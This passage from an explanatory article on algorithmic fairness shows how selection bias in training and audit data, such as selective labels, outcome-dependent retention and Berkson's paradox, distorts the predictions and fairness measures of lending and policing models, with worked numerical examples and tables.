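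When the lender applies these thresholds to all applicants, it approves 80% of group A's good payers but only 50% of group B's. Group B has to meet a higher standard because the lender was stricter with it in the past. That strictness left few of group B's good payers with middling scores in the data, so refusing group B applicants with those scores seemed to cost the lender little.

Kallus and Zhou write the remaining gap as a difference between two shifts. In the notation used here,

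gap in the population = (TPR of A in the population − TPR of A in the data) − (TPR of B in the population − TPR of B in the data)

where TPR is the true positive rate. The two rates in the data cancel out because the adjustment made them equal. In the example, the shift is 0 for group A and −30 percentage points for group B, which leaves a gap of 30 points.

Selection does not create residual unfairness if it shifts both groups' rates by the same amount. Kallus and Zhou proved that the group harmed by the old decisions will be harmed again under certain conditions, in particular when those decisions gave the other group more benefit of the doubt. They did not prove that every adjustment on selected data will fail. In their simulated loan data, the adjusted thresholds were still too strict for the disadvantaged group, even though the scores were correct for every applicant.

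Kallus and Zhou also tested the idea on records from Stop, Question and Frisk, a New York police programme notorious for its treatment of minorities. The records cover only people whom officers stopped. The researchers used the records of people stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon to train a model that predicts whether a search would find no weapon. They then imagined the police using this model to choose whom to stop across the whole city. Here "positive" means innocent, so equal opportunity requires that innocent people in every group be equally likely to be left alone.

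The researchers adjusted the model twice, once for equal opportunity and once for equalized odds. To estimate the results for the city, they gave more weight to combinations of race and police precinct that were rarer among the stops than among residents. These are the shares of innocent people whom the model would wrongly target:

| Group | Equal opportunity, stop records | Equal opportunity, city | Equalized odds, stop records | Equalized odds, city |
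|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% | 14% | 15% |
| Black | 11% | 14% | 14% | 17% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% | 14% | 19% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% | 14% | 22% |
| Other | 11% | 16% | 14% | 17% |

Both models treated the groups equally in the stop records, but across the city both put a heavier burden on innocent people who were not white. In the stop records, the model adjusted for equalized odds missed 20% of the people carrying weapons in every group. Across the city, among people carrying weapons, it would have missed 22% of those who were white but only 12% of those who were White Hispanic.

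The city figures are estimates that depend on a strong assumption. Kallus and Zhou assumed that, within each race and precinct, the people officers had stopped were like other residents in every other feature the model used. These features included officers' reasons for suspicion, which most residents would presumably never have given them. The experiment is good evidence that a fairness adjustment can stop working when the population changes, but the exact percentages may be very inaccurate.

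### Measuring a gap when outcomes are missing

Auditing a lender by comparing only the people it accepted does not avoid these problems. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove that a gap of zero among accepted people does not guarantee a gap of zero in the population, for any of the three fairness measures they studied. For equal opportunity, the check is uninformative because the true positive rate among people the lender approved is always 100%. Kallus and Zhou's comparison could show a gap because they tested a new model on people whom an older policy had selected.

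The auditor could instead use a second model to predict the missing outcomes. Valdrighi and colleagues worked out how its errors affect the result. For the gap between two groups' repayment rates,

estimated gap = true gap + (r_A × e_A − r_B × e_B)

where r is the share of a group that the lender rejected and e is the average amount by which the second model overestimates repayment among those people. Suppose the lender rejects 20% of group A and 60% of group B, and the second model overestimates repayment by 5 percentage points in both groups. This adds 1 point to group A's estimated rate and 3 points to group B's. If the true rates are 80% and 70%, the auditor will see 81% and 73%, a gap of 8 points when the real one is 10. The second model is equally wrong about both groups, but its errors matter more in the group with more rejections.

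If the estimated gap and the distortion in brackets are both below 2 points, the true gap is below 4 points. But the distortion depends on errors about people whose outcomes nobody has seen. Valdrighi and colleagues estimate a limit on it from similar people whom the lender accepted earlier, and encourage the lender to keep varying its decisions so that such people exist. In simulations based partly on real data, their method was about as fair as one with access to every true outcome. The method can do little for kinds of applicants the lender has never accepted.

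Researchers can sometimes reach a conclusion without assuming anything about how selection worked. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, ask whether a decision-maker could replace its current algorithm with a better one. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions in each group, and fairness by the gap between groups in the rate of positive decisions, which does not depend on outcomes. If the current algorithm could be improved on under every possible set of missing outcomes, they can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

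This could matter in court, because under American employment law a selection procedure that disadvantages a protected group may be unlawful if the employer could have used a less discriminatory one that served its purpose equally well. Liu, Molinari and Velez show that an employer cannot always defend itself by arguing that, without performance data on the applicants it rejected, nobody can know whether such an alternative existed. They have yet to apply their method to a real case. The missing data do leave the question open when the current algorithm would be a reasonable choice under some of the possible outcomes.

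## When does selection change what a model learns?

A lender may lose half of its records because borrowers would not answer, its address list was out of date, or a filter deleted incomplete forms. Any of these could ruin a model or barely affect it, depending on which variables affected a person's chance of being included: the features, the group, the outcome, several of these, or none.

Statisticians sort these possibilities into classes that come from research on missing data. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, asked when an analyst can ignore the process that removed some of the data. The answer relied on a condition called "missing at random", which is now one of three standard classes:

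- Data are missing completely at random if everyone has the same chance of inclusion: P(S=1 | X, Y, A) = P(S=1).
- Data are missing at random if the chance depends only on recorded information, such as the features and the group: P(S=1 | X, Y, A) = P(S=1 | X, A).
- Data are missing not at random if the chance still depends on the outcome among people with the same recorded features and group.

The term "missing at random" is confusing because the selection may follow a strict rule. If a lender rejects everyone with a low credit score, its data are missing at random as long as the dataset includes the score.

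Zadrozny carried these classes over to machine learning and added a separate case for selection that depends only on the outcome. Du and Wu (2021), in *Robust Fairness-aware Learning Under Sample Selection Bias*, call this "missing at random-class". By the standard definitions, however, such data are missing not at random, because inclusion depends on a value that nobody recorded for the missing people.

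### Selection on features or group

If a computer fault deletes half of a lender's records at random, the rest are still representative, and the only effect is more sampling error.

Selection on features makes the dataset unrepresentative but can leave an ideal predictor intact. Fan, Davidson and colleagues, in *An Improved Categorization of Classifier’s Sensitivity on Sample Selection Bias*, give the example of a company that posts an offer to some of its customers and trains a model on their responses. The company chose these customers by their known characteristics before anyone had responded, so among customers with the same characteristics, selection had nothing to do with the response. By Bayes' theorem,

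P(Y=1 | X=x, S=1) = P(S=1 | X=x, Y=1) × P(Y=1 | X=x) / P(S=1 | X=x)

The two selection probabilities are equal, so they cancel and leave P(Y=1 | X=x), the true frequency. Suppose the company wrote to 90% of homeowners and 10% of tenants, and 5% of homeowners and 2% of tenants respond to such offers. Tenants will be scarce in the data, but about 2% of those included will have responded, the same rate as among all tenants.

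This works only if the model uses every feature that affected both selection and the outcome. Zadrozny recommends including all the variables that affected selection. In a model of a treatment's side effects, these would include whatever doctors considered when choosing whom to treat.

Even then, selection on features can hurt a model that is too simple. Suppose 60% of borrowers in their twenties repay and 80% of those in their thirties, but the model can only distinguish people under 40 from everyone else. If there are equally many borrowers in their twenties and thirties, the best single figure for people under 40 is 70%. If the data contain nine times as many people in their twenties as in their thirties, the model will learn 62%. A model that could treat each decade separately would learn 60% and 80% in both cases.

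Zadrozny had sorted learning methods by whether selection on features affects them. In the experiment on the Adult income data, however, a decision-tree method classed as sensitive performed very well on the biased samples. Fan and colleagues, including Zadrozny, later argued that the dataset matters as well as the method. A method is safe if it can represent the true pattern, and may be vulnerable if it cannot. Developers rarely know the true pattern, so they cannot assume that a method is safe because it worked on other data.

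Selection on features can also leave a model with too few examples of some kinds of people, which makes its estimates for them unreliable. Unlike the error of an overly simple model, this sampling error shrinks as the lender collects more data, as long as everyone has some chance of being included.

Selection by group can change what a model learns if the model doesn't use group membership as a feature. Suppose two equally large groups give identical answers on a loan application, but 80% of group A repay and 60% of group B do. A model that doesn't use group membership would learn a repayment rate of 70% from representative data, but 78% if group A made up 90% of the data. A model that uses group membership would learn 80% for group A and 60% for group B in both cases. Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues (2020) prove more generally, in *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic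 Fairness*, that when past decisions depended on a sensitive characteristic that also directly affects the outcome, the simple estimate of P(Y | X) stays wrong however much data the developer has.

### Selection on the outcome

Sometimes the outcome affects who is in the data. Fan and colleagues suggest that people with high incomes may be less willing to answer a survey about income, which would distort a model that predicts income from the survey. Medical researchers select on the outcome deliberately in case-control studies, where they recruit people with a disease at a much higher rate than people without it.

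The effect is easiest to calculate using odds, which are the probability of an outcome divided by the probability of its opposite. A 60% chance of repayment means odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Assume that selection depends on the outcome and the group, but that the features make no further difference: P(S=1 | X, Y, A) = P(S=1 | Y, A). For someone in group a with features x, Bayes' theorem gives

P(Y=1 | x, a, S=1) = P(S=1 | Y=1, a) × P(Y=1 | x, a) / P(S=1 | x, a)

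P(Y=0 | x, a, S=1) = P(S=1 | Y=0, a) × P(Y=0 | x, a) / P(S=1 | x, a)

Dividing the first line by the second removes the shared denominator:

odds in the data = [P(S=1 | Y=1, a) / P(S=1 | Y=0, a)] × true odds

The fraction in square brackets is the group's retention ratio, which is the selection probability of people with the positive outcome divided by that of people with the negative outcome. A model that fits the data perfectly therefore learns each person's true odds multiplied by their group's retention ratio.

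Suppose a lender buys its data from a credit bureau that hears about 80% of a group's defaults but only 40% of its repaid loans. The retention ratio is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. A borrower with a 60% chance of repaying has true odds of 1.5, which become 0.75 in the data, and odds of 0.75 correspond to a probability of 0.75/1.75, or about 43%. The same calculation gives these results for other borrowers in the group:

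| True chance of repaying | True odds | Odds in the data | Chance the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.125 | 11% |
| 40% | 0.67 | 0.33 | 25% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.75 | 43% |
| 67% | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 80% | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| 95% | 19 | 9.5 | 90% |

If the lender approves everyone whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 50%, members of this group need a true chance of about 67% to be approved. The lender will reject members whose true chance is between 50% and 67%, even though it meant to approve them.

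Only the ratio between the two reporting rates matters. If the bureau heard about 8% of defaults and 4% of repaid loans, the model would learn the same probabilities, but it would need a larger population to learn them from. A group can also be badly under-represented without this distortion, if people with either outcome are equally likely to be missing.

The same formula describes the group's base rate. For the lender in the first example, the retention ratio was 0.675/0.3 = 2.25. Multiplying the true repayment odds of 4 by this ratio gives odds of 9, which correspond to the 90% repayment rate in the lender's file.

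Favier and colleagues derive this result with the same definition of the ratio, but a later proof in their paper uses the same symbol for its inverse. A retention ratio of 0.5 under one definition is 2 under the other.

Multiplying everyone's odds by the same number does not change their order, so the model still ranks the members of the group correctly. The harm comes from predictions that are too high or too low. A lender that knew the retention ratio could correct them by dividing the odds by it, but it would need information about the missing people to know the ratio.

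### When a decision used unrecorded information

Selection can depend on the outcome even if nobody knew the outcome at the time. Suppose 100 loan applicants hand in identical forms. Half of them have a sound business plan, which a loan officer reads but does not record. Of those with a sound plan, 90% would repay, compared with 50% of the others, so 70 of the 100 would repay. The officer approves 40 of the 50 applicants with sound plans and 10 of the other 50. Of the 50 approved applicants, 36 + 5 = 41 repay, so a model trained on these loans predicts that anyone with this form has an 82% chance of repaying.

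The officer did not know who would repay, but approved 41 of the 70 applicants who would repay and only 9 of the 30 who would default. The retention ratio was about 1.95. If the officer had noted in the file whether each plan was sound, the same decisions would have left the data missing at random, and a model that used this note would have learned the correct figures of 90% and 50%.

Goel and colleagues reach the same conclusion using causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows show which variables affect which. If a computer program made the past decisions from recorded features, a developer can learn P(Y | X, A) from the records of the people the program accepted. If human decision-makers also relied on unrecorded information that directly affects the outcome, the developer cannot learn P(Y | X, A) from the records of accepted people, however many there are. The human decisions do less harm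 if the unrecorded information affects the outcome only through the recorded features. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) also classes selective labels as missing at random only on the assumption that selection depended on observed variables.

If the lender discards rejected applications, the developer cannot work out from the accepted ones how common each kind of applicant was, even when a program made the decisions. Goel and colleagues show that estimating this requires outside knowledge or new data.

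In the loan officer's case, the retention ratio can differ between kinds of applicants. Unrecorded information might strongly affect decisions about people with middling credit scores but hardly affect decisions about people with excellent ones. The model may then rank applicants in the wrong order, and the lender cannot fix this by moving the cut-off for the whole group.

In *DCAST*, Tepeli and Gonçalves (2024) tested a severe form of selection on features and outcome together. For each outcome in 11 datasets, they took 90% of the training examples from one cluster of similar examples and the other 10% from elsewhere. They trained three kinds of model on these samples and tested them on undistorted data. In 10 of the 11 datasets, accuracy fell more than it did with random samples or with two other artificial kinds of bias. The experiment shows that a dataset can have a reasonable number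 of examples for each outcome and still train a model poorly, but not how often real selection is this lopsided.

### Berkson's paradox

When two variables both affect selection, they can appear related in the data even if they are unrelated in the population. This is called Berkson's paradox, after a 1946 account of studies that used hospital patients. Admission rates depend on factors such as symptom severity, and *A critical appraisal of epidemiological studies comes from basic knowledge* notes that people with several diseases are more likely to be in hospital. The mix of diseases in a hospital therefore differs from that in the population it serves.

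Imagine a town of 100,000 people in which 10% have diabetes and 10% have gallstones, and neither disease makes the other more likely. Over some period, the hospital admits 1% of people with neither disease, 20% of people with just one and 36% of people with both:

| | Town | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Both diseases | 1,000 | 360 |
| Diabetes only | 9,000 | 1,800 |
| Gallstones only | 9,000 | 1,800 |
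| Neither | 81,000 | 810 |

In the town, 10% of people have gallstones whether or not they have diabetes. In the hospital, gallstones affect 17% of patients with diabetes (360 of 2,160) and 69% of patients without it (1,800 of 2,610). A model trained on the hospital's records would learn that diabetes strongly protects against gallstones. This happens because patients without diabetes needed another reason to be in hospital, and for most of them it was gallstones.

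The odds formula gives the same figures if people with and without diabetes are treated as two groups. The retention ratio for gallstones is 0.36/0.20 = 1.8 among people with diabetes and 0.20/0.01 = 20 among people without it, so selection multiplied the same true odds by very different numbers. If the two ratios had been equal, gallstones would have looked too common in the hospital, but no false association with diabetes would have appeared. Selection can also hide a real association, as it did in the imaginary health study where ill people without jobs rarely took part.

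*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* describes this in terms of a collider, a variable that two others affect. Analysing only the people in a sample amounts to holding the collider fixed. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) gives the example of skin damage, which can result from sunlight or a genetic predisposition. Even if the two causes are unrelated, a doctor who sees only people with damaged skin will find that those with little sun exposure are more likely to have the predisposition.

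*Observations by a statistical watchdog* describes a real dispute of this kind. Henschen, a well-known professor, claimed from autopsy data that people with hardened arteries were less likely to have cancer. Willem van der Linden, a physician, and the statistician who wrote the article replied with a simple numerical example. Both diseases affect a person's risk of dying, so they could appear negatively related among the dead even if they were unrelated among the living. The example showed that the autopsies were not good evidence for the claim, though it did not prove Henschen wrong.

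A hospital could still use the diabetes model to predict which of its own patients have gallstones, but the model would be badly wrong in a screening programme for the whole town.

### Which fairness properties survive

Pfohl and colleagues used causal graphs to work out how each kind of selection affects fairness. They studied the best possible model of the selected data, so their results do not depend on small samples or poor training. They asked whether this model was guaranteed to have each of three properties in the full population: calibration within each group, sufficiency and separation. Sufficiency means that people with the same score have the same chance of the positive outcome, whatever their group. Separation means that, among people with the same outcome, scores follow the same distribution in every group, which implies equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates.

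These are their results for a model that uses both the features and the group:

| Selection depended on | Calibration | Sufficiency | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features, group or both | Guaranteed | Guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Outcome only | Not guaranteed | Guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Outcome together with features, group or both | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

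"Not guaranteed" means that the property may or may not hold. The odds formula helps explain the middle row. If selection depends only on the outcome, it multiplies everyone's odds by the same number. With a retention ratio of 0.5, people who score 43% have a true chance of 60% in both groups. If the ratio differs between groups, the same score corresponds to a different true chance in each.

A model that ignores the group has the same guarantees of calibration and sufficiency only if people with the same features have the same chance of the positive outcome in every group. Separation is guaranteed only if the model ignores the group and people with the same outcome have the same distribution of features in every group. Pfohl and colleagues list this guarantee only for selection that does not depend on the group, but it seems to hold more widely, because a score based only on such features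 has the same distribution in every group among people with the same outcome, whatever data the model learned from.

To check some of these predictions, they simulated a population, trained models on 50,000 selected people, and tested them on 20,000 people drawn without selection. In one version, people with the positive outcome had an 80% chance of selection and everyone else had a 40% chance, a retention ratio of 2. By the odds formula, a true chance of 50% should then appear as 67%. In another version, the ratio was 0.625 for one group and about 0.31 for the other, so a true chance of 50% should appear as 38% in the first group and 24% in the second. The calibration of the simulated models matched the theory's predictions.

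Selection can also distort an audit of a model that has learned correctly. Suppose a group has 1,000 applicants. Half have high scores and a 90% chance of repaying, and the other half have low scores and a 60% chance. A lender approves only those with high scores. The lender therefore approves 450 of the 750 applicants who would repay, a true positive rate of 60%. If the data include 80% of the high scorers but only 20% of the low scorers, an auditor will find 420 people who repaid, and the model would approve 360 of them. The true positive rate appears to be 86%, although selection depended only on the score and the predicted probabilities are all correct.

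If selection instead depends only on the outcome and the group, the model learns the wrong probabilities, but an auditor can still measure its error rates correctly. Asiaee and Aryan (2026) prove this in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* for a closely related problem, in which an outcome such as a disease becomes more common in one group after a hospital has trained its model. A fixed model's true and false positive rates do not change as long as the mix of features among people with the same outcome and group stays the same. If the credit bureau's data led a lender's model to reject too many good borrowers, an auditor using the same data would still measure the model's low true positive rate correctly.

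Approval rates are less reliable, because they depend on the base rate:

approval rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

Suppose a model approves 75% of a group's good payers and 25% of its defaulters, and 60% of the group would repay. The approval rate is 55%. With a retention ratio of 0.5, the base rate in the data is 43% and the approval rate appears to be 46%. The share of approved people who repay appears to be 69% instead of 82%. Asiaee and Aryan also prove that a useful model which satisfies demographic parity at one set of base rates will not satisfy it at another, except in special cases. A developer who equalises groups' approval rates in such data should therefore expect the rates to differ in the population.

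Goel and colleagues found such gaps when they trained several fairness methods on data with missing records. One method, designed to equalise false positive rates, left a gap of 0.7 percentage points in the Adult training data and 7.3 points in the test data. Another, designed for demographic parity, left a gap of 2.3 points in the training data from the Florida criminal records and 26.5 points in the test data.

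Even with representative data, equal performance can be the wrong goal, because the groups may differ. In the Californian census data used by Pfohl and colleagues, 20% of Hispanic people earned more than $50,000, compared with 50% of White people. The researchers suggest reweighting the whole population so that its features match those of one group, then comparing the model's performance on the reweighted population with its performance on that group. If the results agree, the difference in features can explain the group's unusual error rate. Such differences explained much of the variation in performance between groups when models predicted income, but generally not when they predicted who had public health insurance. The test can't show that a model is good, since a very poor model that ignores group membership can pass it. It also assumes that the data are representative, so a developer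 has to deal with selection bias separately.

### Where self-selection, sampling and exclusion fit

The category of a selection bias does not determine which variables it depends on. Self-selection, sampling and exclusion can each be harmless, as when people toss a coin to decide whether to answer a survey, a collector draws names at random, or an analyst deletes every tenth record to save space. Each can also depend on the features, the outcome or both:

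| Category | Features or group | Outcome | Outcome with features or group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-selection | Older people answer more often, and the file records age | People with high incomes refuse to answer an income survey | Ill people without jobs avoid a health study |
| Sampling | Researchers recruit mostly in cities, and the file records where people live | Researchers recruit extra patients with a rare disease | Informants are quicker to report fraud by foreigners |
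| Exclusion | A study admits nobody under 40 | A bank deletes most honest transactions | A judge jails some defendants for reasons that are not in the file |

Self-selection probably depends on the outcome more often than sampling bias or exclusion does, because people know things about their health, income and opinions that no researcher has recorded. In the surveys of COVID-19 vaccination, weighting by characteristics such as age and sex did not remove the bias. Zadrozny argued that selection on features alone is the most important case for people who build classifiers. That seems more plausible for a company's mailing list than for a voluntary survey.

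Sampling bias more often depends on features such as location or language, since collectors usually choose where to gather data before they know anyone's outcome. These features can still be related to the outcome in ways the dataset doesn't capture. For example, a specialist hospital's patients may be sicker than their records show.

The effect of exclusion depends largely on who or what made the decision. A written rule usually uses recorded features, so its effects are easier to work out, although it may leave some people with no chance of inclusion. Human judgement often also draws on unrecorded information, which makes its effects harder to work out. In survivorship bias, selection usually depends on the outcome, as when a dataset of firms omits those that did badly and closed.

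When a dataset goes through several selection steps, its overall retention ratio is the product of the ratios at each step. Suppose people who repaid are half as likely as defaulters to appear in a credit bureau's records, and a cleaning rule then keeps 90% of the repaid loans but only 45% of the defaults. The ratios are 0.5 and 2, so the overall ratio is 1 and the biases cancel out. If the lender corrected only the cleaning rule, the data would get worse, because the bias from the bureau's records would remain.

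## Why does it matter whether selection bias affects one group or several?

Claims about fairness are usually comparisons between groups. For example, an auditor compares two groups' repayment or approval rates and judges whether the gap is acceptable. If selection bias distorts only one group's rate, the gap is wrong by the full amount of that distortion. If it distorts both, the errors may partly cancel out or add up.

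### Few members or unrepresentative members

People who say a dataset is biased against group B may mean that it contains too few members of the group, or that the members it contains are unrepresentative of the group. Published definitions of under-representation cover both meanings. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) deals with groups that are scarce in the data. In *On the Origins of Sampling Bias*, Zhioua, Binkyte and colleagues (2025) define underrepresentation bias as the change in a measured disparity that results when group proportions in the training data differ from those in the population. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) use almost the same name for a process that discards some of group B's positive cases and keeps all its negative ones, which makes the group smaller and also changes its base rate.

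Suppose group B has 1,000 members, of whom 400 have the positive outcome, so its base rate is 40%. If a collector loses 900 of the records at random, about 40 of the remaining 100 people will have the positive outcome. The estimated base rate will typically be off by about 5 percentage points, but it is as likely to be too high as too low. If the collector instead loses half of the positive cases and nothing else, 800 people remain, of whom 200 have the positive outcome, so the estimated base rate is 25%. This estimate is worse even though it uses more data, and losing half of the positive cases from a group ten times the size would also give 25%.

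A group can be unrepresentative even when its size looks right, as with the two districts in the telephone survey. If the dataset contains the expected 500 members of group B, but 100 are positive cases and 400 are negative, the group's base rate appears to be 20%.

*Conscientious Classification* (2019), a guide for data scientists, warns that close monitoring of one group can create a false association between the group and bad behaviour. Suppose every employee is late on 10 of 200 working days, but a supervisor checks members of group A on 20 of those days and members of group B on 100. The supervisor will record about one late arrival for each member of group A and five for each member of group B. If the file lists only late arrivals, group B appears to be late five times as often. If it also lists the checks that found people on time, the rate of lateness is about 5% in both groups, even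 though group B still has more records.

### One distorted group

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 members, with base rates of 60% and 40%. The table shows what an auditor would find if a collector lost half the cases with a particular outcome from one or both groups. The odds ratio is group A's odds of the positive outcome divided by group B's.

| Missing from the data | Group A | Group B | Gap | Odds ratio |
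|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 2.25 |
| Half of B's positive cases | 60% | 25% | 35 points | 4.5 |
| Half of A's positive cases | 43% | 40% | 3 points | 1.125 |
| Half of the positive cases in both groups | 43% | 25% | 18 points | 2.25 |
| Half of A's negative cases and half of B's positive cases | 75% | 25% | 50 points | 9 |

The gap in the data looks almost twice as large as it really is when only group B loses positive cases, and nearly disappears when only group A does. If group A lost two-thirds of its positive cases, its base rate in the data would be 33%, and group B would appear to have the higher rate.

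Selection bias in one group can also make the groups' base rates appear to differ when they don't. In an example from Blum and Stangl, half of each group has the positive outcome, but half of group B's positive cases are missing from the data, so its base rate appears to be one third. In their model, group A's data is a faithful sample. Each of group B's positive cases stays in the data with probability β, and all its negative cases stay, so β is also the group's retention ratio.

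A small change in β can abruptly alter decisions. In another of their illustrations, the best possible rule picks out half of each group as likely to succeed and is wrong about a third of people. Of every nine people it picks, six therefore have the positive outcome and three do not. If only a third of group B's positive cases stay in the data, those six become two, and negative cases outnumber positive ones even among the most promising members of group B. A model trained to make as few mistakes as possible will then reject the whole group. If slightly more than half of the positive cases had stayed, the model would have learned the best rule.

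In Blum and Stangl's model, group A escapes this harm because the developer can learn a separate rule for each group. If a trained model can't distinguish the groups, bias in one group's data can affect everyone. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each have base rates of 50% and everyone submits identical answers on a form, but half of group B's positive cases are missing from the data. The combined data contain 750 positive cases among 1,750 people, so the trained model predicts 43% for everybody. An auditor would find no gap between the two groups' predictions, although both would be about seven percentage points too low.

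### Several distorted groups

When half of the positive cases are missing from both groups in the table, the gap is 18 points, close to the true gap of 20, but the base rates are far too low. An auditor who compared the groups would reach roughly the right conclusion, but a lender that used the same data to forecast its losses would not.

Selection multiplies each group's odds by its retention ratio, as the previous section showed. Therefore

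odds ratio in the data = (retention ratio of A / retention ratio of B) × true odds ratio

If the two retention ratios are equal, they cancel, and the odds ratio stays at 2.25 however many cases are missing. The gap in percentage points can still shrink or widen. If both groups lost 90% of their positive cases, their base rates in the data would be 13% and 6%, a gap of only 7 points. But if the true base rates were 95% and 90%, losing half of the positive cases from both groups would widen the gap from 5 points to about 9.

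Groups can have equal retention ratios even if they lose very different proportions of their members. A dataset might contain 80% of group A's positive cases and 40% of its negative ones, but only 20% and 10% of group B's. Group B would be badly under-represented, but both retention ratios are 2, so the odds ratio would be correct.

Selection bias can harm one group more than another even when their retention ratios are equal. In the credit bureau example, a ratio of 0.5 led the lender to reject people whose true chance of repaying was between 50% and 67%. If 10% of group A and 30% of group B are in that range, the bias makes the lender reject three times as large a share of group B as of group A.

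In practice, selection may well distort several groups by different amounts. In the imaginary figures for the Dutch benefits office, the retention ratio for wrong applications was 2 among Dutch parents and 8 among the others, which created a gap of about 20 points where none existed.

Diana and Tolbert (2023), in *Correcting Underrepresentation and Intersectional Bias for Classification*, model data in which each group loses an unknown share of its positive cases, and this share can differ between groups. They also allow the groups' true base rates to differ, whereas Blum and Stangl assume that the rates are equal. Assuming equal base rates can be reasonable in some settings, such as crimes that are about equally common in two groups but lead to very different arrest rates, but it rules out many others.

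Diana and Tolbert give the example of the City University of New York, which in the early 1970s adopted an open admissions programme that promised every high school graduate a place at a community college. Before and after the programme, the university may have rejected many members of disadvantaged groups who would have succeeded, and others may never have applied. The records from those years would then lack positive cases from several groups, though not necessarily in the same proportions. The open admissions years could provide a smaller, less biased sample for comparison.

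### Three or more groups

Suppose there is also a group C, with a base rate of 50%, and only group B's data are distorted. Half of group B's positive cases are missing, as before:

| Comparison | True gap | Gap in the data |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 20 points | 35 points |
| C and B | 10 points | 25 points |
| A and C | 10 points | 10 points |

When selection bias distorts one group, it affects only the comparisons that include that group. Six groups form 15 possible pairs, so distorting one group affects five pairs and distorting two affects nine. The comparison between the two distorted groups may still be roughly right if their retention ratios are similar.

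Some auditors compare every group with a single reference group rather than comparing groups in pairs. If the reference is group B, every gap in the report will be wrong. Comparing each group with the overall average is also misleading, because the average includes the distorted data. With three equally large groups, the true average is 50%, but the average in the data is 46%. Group C therefore appears to be 4 points above average, although its data are accurate and it is exactly average.

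Groups can also overlap. A population might have equal numbers of immigrant women, immigrant men, native-born women and native-born men, each group with a base rate of 50%. If half of the positive cases are missing among immigrant women and everyone else's data are complete, the base rate for immigrant women appears to be 33%. An auditor who compares the sexes finds rates of 43% for women and 50% for men. Another who compares immigrants with the native-born finds 43% for immigrants and 50% for the native-born. Neither auditor can tell from these rates that the problem is confined to immigrant women.

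Checking every combination soon becomes impractical. Ten overlapping groups produce 1,024 possible combinations, many with few people in them. Diana and Tolbert instead estimate one loss rate for each group and combine these rates for people who belong to several. To do this, they assume that memberships are independent, so that someone's sex, for example, does not help predict their race. They accept that this is a simplification. Their approach would probably work poorly for the immigrant women, whose losses do not come from separate biases against women and immigrants.

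### Discrimination can make a group look better

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) shows that unfair selection can make the mistreated group look better. It combines a classic economic model of discrimination with selective labels and a decision-maker who used unrecorded information.

Suppose the loan officer who read business plans without recording them now has applicants from two groups. As before, half of each group have sound plans, and 90% of those applicants would repay, compared with 50% of the others. The officer approves everyone in group A but only the applicants with sound plans in group B, so 70% of group A's borrowers repay, compared with 90% of group B's. A model trained on these loans will favour group B, the group the officer discriminated against. The paper calls this bias reversal.

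The officer's strictness gave group B a retention ratio of about 3.9, while group A's was 1. In the earlier example of residual unfairness, a lender was also stricter with group B, but the group then faced a higher standard because the developer used the data to set a separate threshold for each group. To predict which group a model will favour, an analyst therefore has to know how past discrimination affected the data and how the developer will use them.

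### The "fair world" framework

Much of the earlier research treated fairness as a constraint that a model meets by giving up some accuracy. Favier and colleagues point out that this loss is hard to interpret when accuracy is measured on biased data. They instead imagine a "fair world" in which some fairness criterion holds, and treat the dataset as a distorted view of it. They aim for a model that would be accurate in the fair world, even if it looks less accurate on the dataset.

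They consider two versions of the fair world. In the first, statistical parity, the positive outcome is equally common in every group. In the second, which they call "We're All Equal", people with the same features have the same chance of the positive outcome regardless of group, but the groups may still differ in their features and therefore in their base rates.

Favier and colleagues prove that, under statistical parity, any dataset could have come from a world with equal base rates through selection bias. For example, if the base rates in the data are 60% for group A and 25% for group B, the odds ratio is 4.5. A world with equal base rates would produce these figures if group A's retention ratio were 4.5 times group B's. Some set of retention ratios can therefore explain any gap, and only knowledge of how people entered the data can show whether those ratios are plausible.

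"We're All Equal" is easier to test. If it holds, and if selection depended only on the outcome and the group, one group's odds must be the same multiple of the other's for every combination of features. The paper illustrates this with two small invented datasets about men and women with different degrees. These are the odds of the positive outcome:

| Highest degree | Dataset 1, men | Dataset 1, women | Dataset 2, men | Dataset 2, women |
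|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Master's | 0.75 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Doctorate | 1 | 0.67 | 2 | 2 |

In dataset 1, men's odds are 1.5 times women's at both the master's and doctoral levels, so selection from a "We're All Equal" world could have produced it. In dataset 2, men's odds are four times women's at the master's level and the same as women's at the other levels, which does not fit that explanation. With real data, sampling error would make the ratios vary a little between levels even if the explanation were right.

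An analyst still cannot tell from Dataset 1 alone whether selection bias distorted the data for one group or both. A third of the women's positive cases could be missing, or a third of the men's negative cases, or cases could be missing from both groups in different proportions. There could also have been no selection bias, if men really do have better chances than women with the same degree.

### Why a correct model can show a gap

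Finding the correct model, which gives each person's true chance of the positive outcome, does not always avoid these problems. In a world with equal base rates, the model's average prediction is the same for every group, but Favier and colleagues prove that the averages can differ when an auditor tests the model on biased data.

Suppose half the people in each of two groups have an 80% chance of the positive outcome, and the other half have a 20% chance. Both base rates are 50%. Each group has 1,000 members, and group B loses half of its positive cases:

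| Group B | Before selection | Positive cases kept | Negative cases kept | Left in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance | 500 | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| 20% chance | 500 | 50 | 400 | 450 |

The correct model's average prediction for group B's remaining records is

(300 × 0.8 + 450 × 0.2) / 750 = 0.44

For group A it is still 50%. The model has a 6-percentage-point gap on the data but none in the population. Most of the missing people came from the half with good prospects, so those who remain have worse prospects on average.

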